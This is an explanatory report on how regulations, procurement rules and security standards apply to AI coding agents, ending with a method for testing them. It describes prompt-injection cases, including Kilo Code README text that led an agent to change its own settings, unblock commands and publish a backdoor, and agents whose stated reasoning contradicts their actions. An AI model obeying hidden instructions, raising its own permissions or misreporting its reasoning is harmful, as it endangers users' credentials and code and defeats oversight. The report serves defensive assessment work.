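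Australia's Secretary for Home Affairs can also ban a product outright by issuing a direction that departments and similar bodies must obey. According to Mallesons, a February 2025 direction bars the products, applications and web services of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from their systems and requires them to remove existing copies. The Secretary could use the same power to ban a desktop agent such as OpenClaw.

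A ban on one company's products would leave some cases unclear, because many agents let the user choose the model. An agent from another vendor that sends its requests to DeepSeek's own service would probably breach the direction, since it covers web services. If the agent ran a freely downloadable DeepSeek model on a department's own server, whether it breached the direction would depend on whether the model counts as a product. A department's list of agents should therefore also record which models each one can use.

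## Checking United States purchasing and consumer protection rules

The payroll company may also want to sell its software to a US federal agency. The United States has no general product-security law like the Cyber Resilience Act, only narrower laws for some products. For example, makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities, and California requires reasonable security features in devices that connect to the internet. Neither law applies to coding agents or payroll software. The federal government therefore sets security terms mainly through its purchasing contracts. Those terms bind the companies that sell to it and some of their suppliers, but not an agent vendor that sells only to private firms.

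Government contracts mostly regulate what the government receives, but a coding agent normally stays with the contractor. It therefore matters whether each rule covers an agent that runs on a contractor's laptop and writes code the government later buys.

### The supplier attestation, from required to optional

In 2020 attackers got into the build process of SolarWinds, a company whose network software many federal agencies used, and hid malicious code in genuine updates. President Biden responded on 12 May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021). The White House budget office, OMB (2022), summarised the order as requiring the government to buy only software that is developed securely. The order left the details to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but required it to cover certain subjects, including how producers document and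 minimise their dependence on products used to develop, build and edit software. That description also fits coding agents well, though they came later.

In September 2022, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-22-18 to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using their software. CISA published the standard version, the common form, in March 2024. The producer's chief executive or a delegate had to confirm, among other things, that the producer separated and protected its development and build environments, encrypted credentials, and took reasonable steps to document and minimise products that created undue risk in those environments.

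That last point is the closest a general US purchasing rule has come to covering the agent on the laptop. But a company could honestly sign the form while its agents ran with programmers' full access, if it considered the risk acceptable. The form also required only a promise, not test results.

On 23 January 2026 OMB dropped the government-wide requirement. A two-page memorandum by its director, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026, M-26-05), rescinds M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. Vought argues that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and ignored insecure hardware. He gives no evidence for this, though the form's defenders would also find it hard to show that signed promises prevented attacks. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the new approach to create more uncertainty for companies that sell software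 to the government (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

The memorandum doesn't repeal the 2021 order, and agencies can still ask for a good deal:

- They may still use the common form.
- They may write contracts that require a current software bill of materials on request. For a cloud platform, Vought says the contract should ask for the components of the live production service.
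- They must keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware, and adopt assurance policies that match their risks.

The inventory covers an agent on an agency's own computer but not one on a contractor's laptop. The payroll company might therefore have to sign the form for one agency and nothing for another, so it has to read each contract. An agency that cares about coding agents should ask about them directly, because a bill of materials doesn't list them.

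### Agents that run in the cloud

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the main check on cloud services that federal agencies use for unclassified information. It assesses each service against a standard set of controls at a low, moderate or high level, and other agencies can reuse the result. In June 2025, the government authorised Claude for work at the high level.

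FedRAMP assesses a provider's cloud service. A coding agent's model may run in an authorised service while its harness runs on an employee's laptop with the employee's permissions. The agency then has to judge the harness when it approves its own computers, and the model's authorisation is little evidence of whether the harness asks before running a command. FedRAMP fits better when an agent works entirely in the vendor's cloud, because the assessment can cover the machines where the agent runs commands.

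FedRAMP generally does not apply when the payroll company uses an agent that sends its source code to a model, because no federal agency is using that cloud service. This is true even if an agency later buys the finished program. That changes when the contract involves protected government information, as many defence contracts do.

### Defence contractors' machines

The Defense Department's contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors to apply NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements, to systems that hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret. The department checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under the schedule it adopted in 2025, contractors began by assessing themselves, and from 10 November 2026 many contracts were to require a certificate from an outside assessor.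 A senior official at each contractor must also affirm compliance every year, and a knowingly false statement can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act.

These rules can cover a coding agent on a programmer's laptop. SP 800-171 limits access to authorised users and processes acting on their behalf, a description that fits a coding agent. It also requires least privilege and control over software that users install. But coverage depends on the information the laptop handles, not on who buys the code. If a programmer writes a scheduling program for the Navy without handling controlled information, only a short list of basic safeguards applies, even though the Navy will run the agent's code.

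The programmer can trigger the full rules without noticing by giving the agent a controlled specification, because the text may go to a model in a vendor's data centre. The defence clause requires a cloud provider that holds such information for a contractor to meet FedRAMP's moderate level or an equivalent. Using a consumer subscription that doesn't meet it would put the company in breach of its contract, even if the agent worked perfectly. A certificate also lasts up to three years, while the agent's model and tools may change within weeks, so an assessor's approval is weak evidence of how the current version behaves.

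Congress added rules on AI itself in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write it into contracts. Contractors have no duties under that section until the terms appear in their contracts, and it focuses on AI the department acquires rather than tools a contractor keeps. Section 1532 affects contractors' laptops because it bars DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and, with narrow exceptions, from contractors' work for the department. Like Australia's direction, it excludes one supplier and sets no security test for the others.

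### The new clause on AI contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, now has a contract clause that expressly covers agents. The clause is considerably narrower than its first draft, from March 2026, which could have covered the payroll company's laptops. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *AI for GSA Contractors*, read the draft as applying both to AI that a contractor delivers and to AI that it uses to perform a contract. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) listed a duty to disclose any AI system used in performance. The draft's scope was not entirely clear, because GSA, in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), told officials to insert the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which suggests that it applied only when the government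 was buying AI.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, after criticism from industry and a second draft in June. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems, including "performance-support systems", even if those systems incidentally process government data.

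An agent that helps the payroll company write its product is almost certainly one of those internal systems. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the clause covers the delivery of AI, not its use. It adds that a contracting officer can keep the clause in a contract, and that other duties to protect government information still apply.

The clause does a good deal more when an agency buys the agent for its own programmers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that "agentic system" is among the listed products. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the main duties:

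- The system must give the government commercially reasonable ways to oversee it, intervene and trace its work.
- When it takes agentic steps, it must make a summary of the steps it records available to users and administrators.
- Government data must generally stay on agreed premises or in services with FedRAMP authorisation.
- The contractor may not use government data to train models without permission in the contract.
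- The contractor must report relevant security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.

The record of steps could help an agency tell whether the agent or an employee ran a command. But the duty concerns a summary of what the system records, so the summary would contain little if the harness records little. The incident duty is also harder to apply to agents than to chatbots. Mondaq describes it as covering incidents that affect a language model used in the contract and may affect government data. If an attacker replaces the agent's editor extension and steals a programmer's keys, the vendor might argue that the attack did not affect the model. An agency that wants reports of such attacks should require them in the contract.

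The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from the standard purchasing rules before it completes a formal rulemaking. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and GSA is adding it to existing supply schedule contracts through mass modifications. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model can be responsible for duties that depend on that company, such as giving notice of changes, so the vendor needs matching terms in its contract with that company.

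| Rule | Does it cover an agent on a contractor's laptop that writes code for the government? |
|---|---|
| Supplier attestation | Indirectly, if the agency still asks for the form |
| FedRAMP | Generally not, unless the contract applies it to cloud services that receive government information |
| SP 800-171 and CMMC | Yes, if the laptop handles controlled defence information |
| GSA's AI clause | Normally not, because the agent is an internal system |
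| Section 1532 on DeepSeek | Yes, for work on defence contracts |
| Order excluding a supplier | Probably, if the contractor uses the agent to perform a covered contract |

### Excluding a supplier: the Anthropic case

The last row of the table covers a power the Defense Department used against Anthropic in 2026. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations in early March relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

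The narrower statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert sensitive defence systems. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the statute is aimed at covert acts and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the department had not properly considered less intrusive measures, that the wrong official had written the risk assessment, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

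Even a valid designation under that statute would affect few programmers' laptops. The statute covers technology bought for inclusion in a sensitive defence system, and the regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract".

The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under this statute, two to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks.

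Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also accepted that a clean break was more practical than reviewing each use of Claude, and found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy.

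Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind. A broader reading, in her view, would let the government designate any contractor that openly enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. The majority's reading fits the broad ordinary meaning of "manipulate", but hers better explains why Congress placed the word beside "sabotage" and "maliciously".

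The two rulings are compatible on the definition, because the statutes use different words and the majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive. They disagree about why the department acted, and they describe Anthropic's control over its models differently. Lin's order records as undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The majority was concerned with training, which happens before delivery. The government tests each new model before use, which may reveal many refusals but could miss a rare one that occurs during an operation.

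The designation is not evidence that Claude Code is unsafe to run on a laptop, and a vendor's product isn't necessarily secure because the vendor lacks one. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than other "black box" models.

The designation still matters to contractors because their contracts can enforce it. National Law Review explains that a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars contractors from providing or using excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause very probably covers a programmer's use of Claude Code to write software for the Defense Department under such a contract. It is much less clear whether it covers a company-wide accounting tool that uses Claude, so some contractors may remove every Anthropic product to be safe. They also need to check other vendors' agents that can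 run on Claude.

The article also warns that, on the majority's reading, any developer able to push software updates could count as a supply-chain risk. Most coding agents update themselves, so this reading would cover their developers. The article is extrapolating from a case with unusual facts, but the ruling does leave vendors less certain about what could get them excluded.

The case was still open as of mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The California court has permanently blocked the other designation, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors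 to treat the FASCSA designation as an active requirement.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against vendors even if they never sell to the government. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

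The commission has used this power on software security for years. In a 2020 case it alleged that the video-meeting company Zoom had exaggerated its encryption and had secretly installed a small program on Mac computers that bypassed a browser safeguard and stayed there after users deleted the main application. Claims of deception and unfairness could also apply to agents. A vendor that advertises its agent as isolated may be deceiving customers if the agent's commands can reach every file. A vendor that ships a privileged agent with a serious known flaw may be acting unfairly, even if it promised nothing.

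Section 5 doesn't list security controls, so a vendor has to work out what is reasonable from past cases and general standards. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to stop or change. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Instead, it typically obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it violates that order.

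For the agent on the contractor's laptop, the FTC's power mainly covers what the vendor promised the contractor. Vendors can reduce the risk of a deception case by plainly describing their products' limits, as Anthropic does when it warns that Claude Code's folder boundary is only a prompt. They could still face an unfairness case, because a customer who has read the warning may have no practical way to avoid the harm.

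## Choosing security standards to measure against

NIS2 requires "appropriate" security, the FTC expects reasonable security, and the Cyber Resilience Act leaves much to the manufacturer's own risk assessment. The payroll company cannot tell from any of these what to check on a particular agent, so it will probably turn to published standards.

Standards differ in what an assessor examines. Some cover an organisation, including its policies, assignment of responsibilities and reviews of its own work. Others cover how a company makes software, a finished product, or how an agent behaves when somebody tries to mislead it. A vendor can do well on one and badly on another. The payroll company needs evidence about the vendor's process to find out whether the vendor protects its release credentials, and a test of the agent to find out whether a hidden instruction can make it copy a key.

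| Standard | What it examines | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Published, with certificates from outside auditors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Published, with certificates from outside auditors |
| NIST SP 800-218 | How a producer develops software | Version 1.1 final, version 1.2 issued as a draft |
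| NIST SP 800-218A | How a producer develops AI models | Final |
| UK Software Security Code of Practice | How a supplier builds and maintains software | Published, voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | An AI system, from design to disposal | Published, voluntary |
| Harmonised standards for the Cyber Resilience Act | A product and its maker's handling of flaws | In preparation |
| NIST control overlays for agents | A system that contains agents | Proposed |
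| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ways in which agents fail | Published, no certificate |

### NIST's framework for software development

NIST SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), recommends practices for anyone who makes software. US agencies used to require a supplier attestation that drew on it, so many software companies have already compared themselves with it. NIST finalised version 1.1 in February 2022 and issued a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, lists the new version only as a draft, so a contract that refers to the SSDF should name the version.

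The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) divides its practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice has numbered tasks, with examples that a company may follow or ignore. The draft isn't meant as a checklist, and each company defines terms such as "qualified person" for itself, so two companies can follow the same practice and end up with quite different protection.

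Three tasks concern the places where a coding agent works:

- **PO.5.1** covers the development, build, test and distribution environments, which a company should separate and protect. The examples include cutting internet access to what is necessary and minimising direct human access to build services.
- **PO.5.2** covers programmers' own machines, which should give "users and services" only the functions and permissions they need. The company should monitor every use of privileged access, and might give programmers one machine for development and another for everything else.
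- **PS.1.1** limits access to code and settings to authorised "personnel, tools, and services". Its examples include tracing each change to an individual account and having the code's owner approve changes made by others.

Much of this fits a coding agent well. An agent is a tool, so under PS.1.1 somebody has to authorise it before it can reach the code. PO.3.2 fits even better, because its examples include assessing the security of each tool, checking where it came from and watching its logs for anomalous behaviour. A company that did this might have noticed Cline installing a second agent on its programmers' laptops.

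The wording works less well when the agent acts under a programmer's account. Version control records the agent's changes under her name, so the company can meet the example on individual accounts even though the record doesn't show whether she or the agent wrote a line. Read literally, the approval example doesn't require anyone else to review her agent's edits to the overtime module she owns, because nobody else has changed her code. Least privilege also depends on whose needs the company considers. A programmer who publishes releases needs the publishing key, and her agent can use it too, even though it doesn't need the key to fix the overtime bug.

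NIST staff members Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge this problem in the August 2026 NIST post *Back to the Future* and recommend running local agents inside a hardened harness or an isolated container.

The example on build services has a different weakness. It limits only human access, so it would not have covered Cline's bug-sorting agent. Following other examples under the same task would have helped, because they involve separating the components within an environment, and Cline's agent shared storage with the release job.

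A company can fix most of these gaps by giving each agent its own account and reading "user" to include agents. Two additions in the draft also help. Task PO.6.1 calls for companies to improve their development environments as new tools arrive, with logs detailed enough to reconstruct security-related actions quickly. Practice PS.4, which matters more for judging the agent's vendor, recommends staged updates, a way to return to the previous version and, preferably, customer control over updates. A customer able to delay an update by a day would have avoided the malicious Nx packages.

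NIST published the AI companion, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. NIST (2025) describes it as adding practices specific to developing AI models, such as protecting training data and model weights. It can help a buyer question a model provider, but it does not fill the remaining gap. The payroll company, which trains no models, will find little in it about an agent on a laptop.

### NIST's work on agents: what exists and what is planned

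NIST also has projects that deal with agents directly, but so far they have produced few controls that an assessor could use. Searches for these projects may need both old and new terms, because federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026, while older documents keep the old term.

The control overlays would be the most useful to an assessor. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which FedRAMP uses to assess cloud services. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a standard baseline. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. DHInsights reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft early in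 fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) and still lists both agent overlays as proposed.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is more general. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that any organisation can aim for, to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. The preliminary draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 but never defines AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. The profile covers coding agents, but also almost any other product with an AI feature.

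NIST planned a fuller public draft of its Cyber AI Profile for 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, still treats participants' comments as material for that draft. Participants asked how stable the profile would be over time, a fair concern for a document about products that change monthly.

On 17 February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three kinds of work: helping industry write standards and keeping the United States influential in international standards bodies; supporting open-source protocols for agents; and researching agents' security and identity. NIST promised guidelines in the following months but named none. The initiative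 sets no requirements, so a vendor's claim that its product is "aligned" with it means very little.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it helped produce ten voluntary practices for handling agents that bypass their operators' controls. The practices are meant for companies that train and evaluate advanced models, so they are of little use to the payroll company.

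The project on agent identity has made the most progress. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards apply to agents. It received more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles based partly on them. Under these principles, as described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes are higher, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its own actions.

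NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, lists the original paper, a summary of the comments and an online resource hub on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further comments. The ten principles are a good source of questions for a vendor, but they appeared as a blog post and nobody can certify a product against them.

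### ISO, British, European and OWASP documents

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for information security. An organisation that follows it assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects what fails. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex, and the organisation must record which ones it applies and why. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, follows the same pattern for AI, with requirements on policy, responsibilities, suppliers and the effects of AI systems on people. A company can be certified to either standard while its agents run with programmers' full permissions, if it has assessed the risk and accepted it under its own criteria.

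The Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, is one of two voluntary codes from the UK government. It has 14 principles for companies that sell software. Under two of them, suppliers should protect the build environment from unauthorised access, and control and log changes to it. Both apply to an agent in a build pipeline as much as to an employee.

The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, from January 2025, has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard separates the duties of developers, who build an AI system, from those of "system operators", who install one. The payroll company is a system operator for its coding agent, so it has its own requirements to meet if it adopts the standard.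 EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard, so a vendor that meets it is not legally presumed to comply with the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act.

The harmonised standards for the Cyber Resilience Act will have that effect once the EU cites them. In 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for 41 of them. Those for the general framework and vulnerability handling are due by 30 August 2026, and those for particular products, such as browsers and password managers, by 30 October 2026. Most coding agents would need the standards for general technical requirements, because they are in the default class. Those are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act's main duties begin, so vendors will have to design their agents' isolation and default settings before they can read the final text.

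OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers and unexpected code execution. The last entry, "rogue agents", covers agents that depart from their intended purpose. Of these documents, the list deals most directly with how agents behave, and it works well for deciding what to test. It has no pass mark, so a vendor can truthfully say it considered all ten risks after only a brief discussion.

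### Least privilege under three standards

Most of these documents include least privilege, but an assessor would look for different evidence under each. The table applies three of them to the payroll company's coding agent when it fixes the overtime bug under the programmer's account.

| Standard | Evidence an assessor would want | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Access policy, list of privileged accounts, records of regular reviews | Pass, because managers approved the programmer's rights and the agent has no account to list |
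| SSDF, draft 1.2 | Settings of her machine, permissions on the code, logs of privileged access | Pass if she needs her rights, though the logs show the agent's commands under her name |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The agent's permissions on other systems, the need for each, and a risk assessment | Fail if the agent can use a publishing key that its work does not require |

The results differ because only the European standard has a requirement about the permissions of the AI system itself. A careful ISO auditor might still find the problem, since the company must assess its risks and an agent with a publishing key is a large risk. But auditors sample what a company has documented, and a company that forgot about its agents has no documents on them. The SSDF has no official assessor, so in practice a customer asks for the evidence and decides whether it is good enough.

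EN 304 223 also has a weakness, because it allows the permissions that an AI system requires for its function, and a vendor can argue that a general coding agent may need almost any program on the machine. OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it tried to isolate Codex on Windows. A single list of permissions for the whole agent also doesn't record that the network access was only for downloading the date package and should have ended a minute later. Australia's ISM-2157 is stricter because it ties a tool's permissions to the specific task. OWASP's principle of "least agency" also limits autonomy, so that an agent has no more than its job needs.

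### Why a company's certificate says little about one version

An ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate covers a vendor's management system within a stated scope. It normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. Auditors look at whether the company follows its own procedures, but they don't test whether a hidden instruction can mislead the agent. Vendors often display these certificates on their sales pages, and buyers tend to read them as approval of the product.

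A certificate's scope can also leave out the product. When AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, the services it named included Amazon Q Business but not Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant. The certificate was accurate but gave customers no information about Q Developer. Eight months later an attacker got malicious code into a release of Q Developer. A certificate can predate the product too. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, about six weeks before it first released Claude Code. Later audits may have covered Claude Code, but a buyer would have to check the current scope to know.

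Even a certificate with the right scope and date covers how the company works, while an agent's security depends on a combination of model, harness, settings and tools that may last only a few weeks. The vendor can replace the model without changing the program's version number, and the customer can add an MCP server that no auditor has seen.

A certificate is still useful as evidence of the vendor's habits. Cline ignored a researcher's report for more than five weeks and then deleted the wrong token, and Aqua Security failed to replace some of its credentials after the first Trivy break-in. An audit can examine how a company handles reports and replaces credentials, although it cannot guarantee that the company will do either well under pressure. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the vendor excluded. It should also ask for evidence about the version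 it will install, such as a signed build record of the kind SLSA defines and test results for the current model and harness.

### Whether agents need standards of their own

In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue for extending existing standards. They say people mostly repeat old mistakes with agents by sharing passwords, issuing keys that never expire and granting more access than the job requires. Standards against these mistakes already exist. OAuth 2.0 lets a program act with a limited token instead of a password, and SPIFFE gives each program its own identity. Newer additions can tie a token to its holder, which prevents many kinds of theft, or describe in detail what the token permits. Companies can adopt much of this now, and their security staff already know how it works.

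A theft in August 2025 supports their argument. Attackers stole the tokens that connected a sales chatbot called Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to query the data of more than 700 organisations over ten days. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), writing for the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, report that the tokens never expired, were never replaced and had no limits on scope. Short-lived tokens with narrow scope, a security measure that is not specific to AI, would have greatly reduced the damage.

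Srinivasan and Rao also describe a case that existing standards handle badly. In the coding agent Kilo Code, text hidden in a project's README file could lead the agent to edit its own settings, allow commands that the user had blocked, and publish a change containing a backdoor without asking. An assessor who checked accounts, tokens and access reviews would have found no problem, because the agent used permissions the programmer legitimately had. The coalition addresses this with a rule that instructions in ordinary language must never be able to change an agent's permissions. That rule is hard to derive from a standard written for people and conventional programs, which don't change their own restrictions after reading a text file.

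Readers made a related objection under the NIST post. One argued that a company authorises an agent at a single moment, but the agent may then switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to its goal. Each step can be valid on its own while the steps together go beyond what anyone approved. Existing identity systems may also be less ready than Fisher and Galluzzo suggest. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents expect fine-grained answers from systems whose use is still maturing.

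In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asked which existing frameworks suit agents and where established practices may be inappropriate. It focused on risks that come from the model, including misbehaviour that no attacker caused.

How many new rules agents need depends largely on which failures do the most harm. The attacks through Nx, Trivy and LiteLLM all relied on stolen publishing credentials, which existing standards cover well. The Cline incident began when an agent followed instructions in a stranger's text, and only a rule written for agents deals with that directly. Public reports probably overstate the share of incidents that involve stolen credentials, because they favour incidents that outsiders can see.

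Extending an existing standard can be slow. NIST proposed overlays that adapt an existing catalogue, but 14 months later it had no draft for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate moved faster, adding its controls for agents in one revision of its manual. The Australian approach seems better for most of the work, because assessors already use the manual and organisations don't have to learn a second system.

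A new standard is most needed for measurement. Buyers can't learn from better rules on accounts how often an agent obeys a hidden instruction. Two vendors that test for this can choose different attacks and count successes differently, which makes their published figures impossible to compare.

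## Testing an agent before approving it

To find out how often its coding agent would obey an instruction hidden in a bug report, the payroll company has to run the agent on such cases and count the failures, or pay somebody to do it. Singapore published two guides to this work in October 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which covers agents of every kind, on 14 October. The next day the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released a Security Assessment Handbook for Agentic AI Coding Assistants. On its *Publications* page, the agency describes the handbook as support for security practitioners and developers who want to adopt these tools more securely. The agency also calls it the Handbook on the Secure Use of AI Coding Assistants in a summary on its *Speeches* page.

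AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the starter kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell coding agents, so a buyer should add any test cases that a vendor might prefer to leave out.

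For a coding agent, the four steps become seven jobs, and the order matters. The company locks the version and settings, defines the outcomes it will not accept, builds a test environment, runs ordinary and hostile cases, counts the results, decides whether to approve the agent, and repeats the test after updates.

### Fixing the version and settings

A test result holds only for the configuration that produced it, so the company should record the exact model name, the harness version, the operating system, the account the agent runs under, the approval mode, and every extension, MCP server and instruction file. Most of this is already in the inventory.

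The payroll company should test the settings its programmers use, which may differ from the ones in its policy. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers run coding agents with automatic approval switched on, so hardly anyone watches what the agents do. If the company tests an agent that asks before each command, but half its programmers have turned that prompt off, the test doesn't cover how those programmers use the agent. The company can test both modes or lock the setting.

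### Defining forbidden outcomes

The company should decide what counts as a failure before the first run. Otherwise the testers, who may want the tool, will be tempted to explain away whatever happens. Each definition should be specific enough to check against a log, such as "the agent sent a key to an outside address" rather than "the agent behaves unsafely," which is open to argument.

| Forbidden outcome | Evidence |
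|---|---|
| A key or salary record leaves the machine | Network records contain a decoy key or a made-up employee |
| The agent runs a command that only an outsider's text asked for | Command log, compared with the programmer's request |
| The agent installs a package that nobody approved | Log of the test registry |
| The agent changes its own permissions | Settings files before and after the run |
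| The agent changes or deletes files outside the project | Copies of the disk before and after the run |
| The agent publishes code or starts a release | Log of the test code-hosting service |

A reviewer who checks an agent's commands one by one can miss an attack. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026), summarising the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum on agents, describes one in which the agent takes a series of steps that each look legitimate but together leak protected information.

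Looking only at the final result is no better, because the payroll agent might fix the overtime bug correctly but read a file of cloud passwords on the way. The starter kit therefore covers the whole task, including which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. Reading a password file without sending it anywhere is a near miss. The company should record these separately because they show which permissions to remove.

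According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, the kit also calls for testing the agent's reasoning. Testers should give the agent's written reasoning less weight than the logs, because a model's account of why it did something can be wrong. If the agent writes "I will ignore this suspicious instruction" and then follows the instruction, the run is still a failure.

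### Building the test environment

The agent should work on a copy of the payroll code, on a machine that contains no real credentials and cannot connect to real systems. A virtual machine that the testers delete after each run is best, because files left over from one run can affect the next.

A test can't show whether an agent would leak a key if the test machine has no key on it. The machine therefore needs fake versions of what an attacker would want: keys that unlock nothing and record any attempt to use them, invented salary records, a small package registry, and a stand-in for the code-hosting service. These should sit where the inventory found the real ones.

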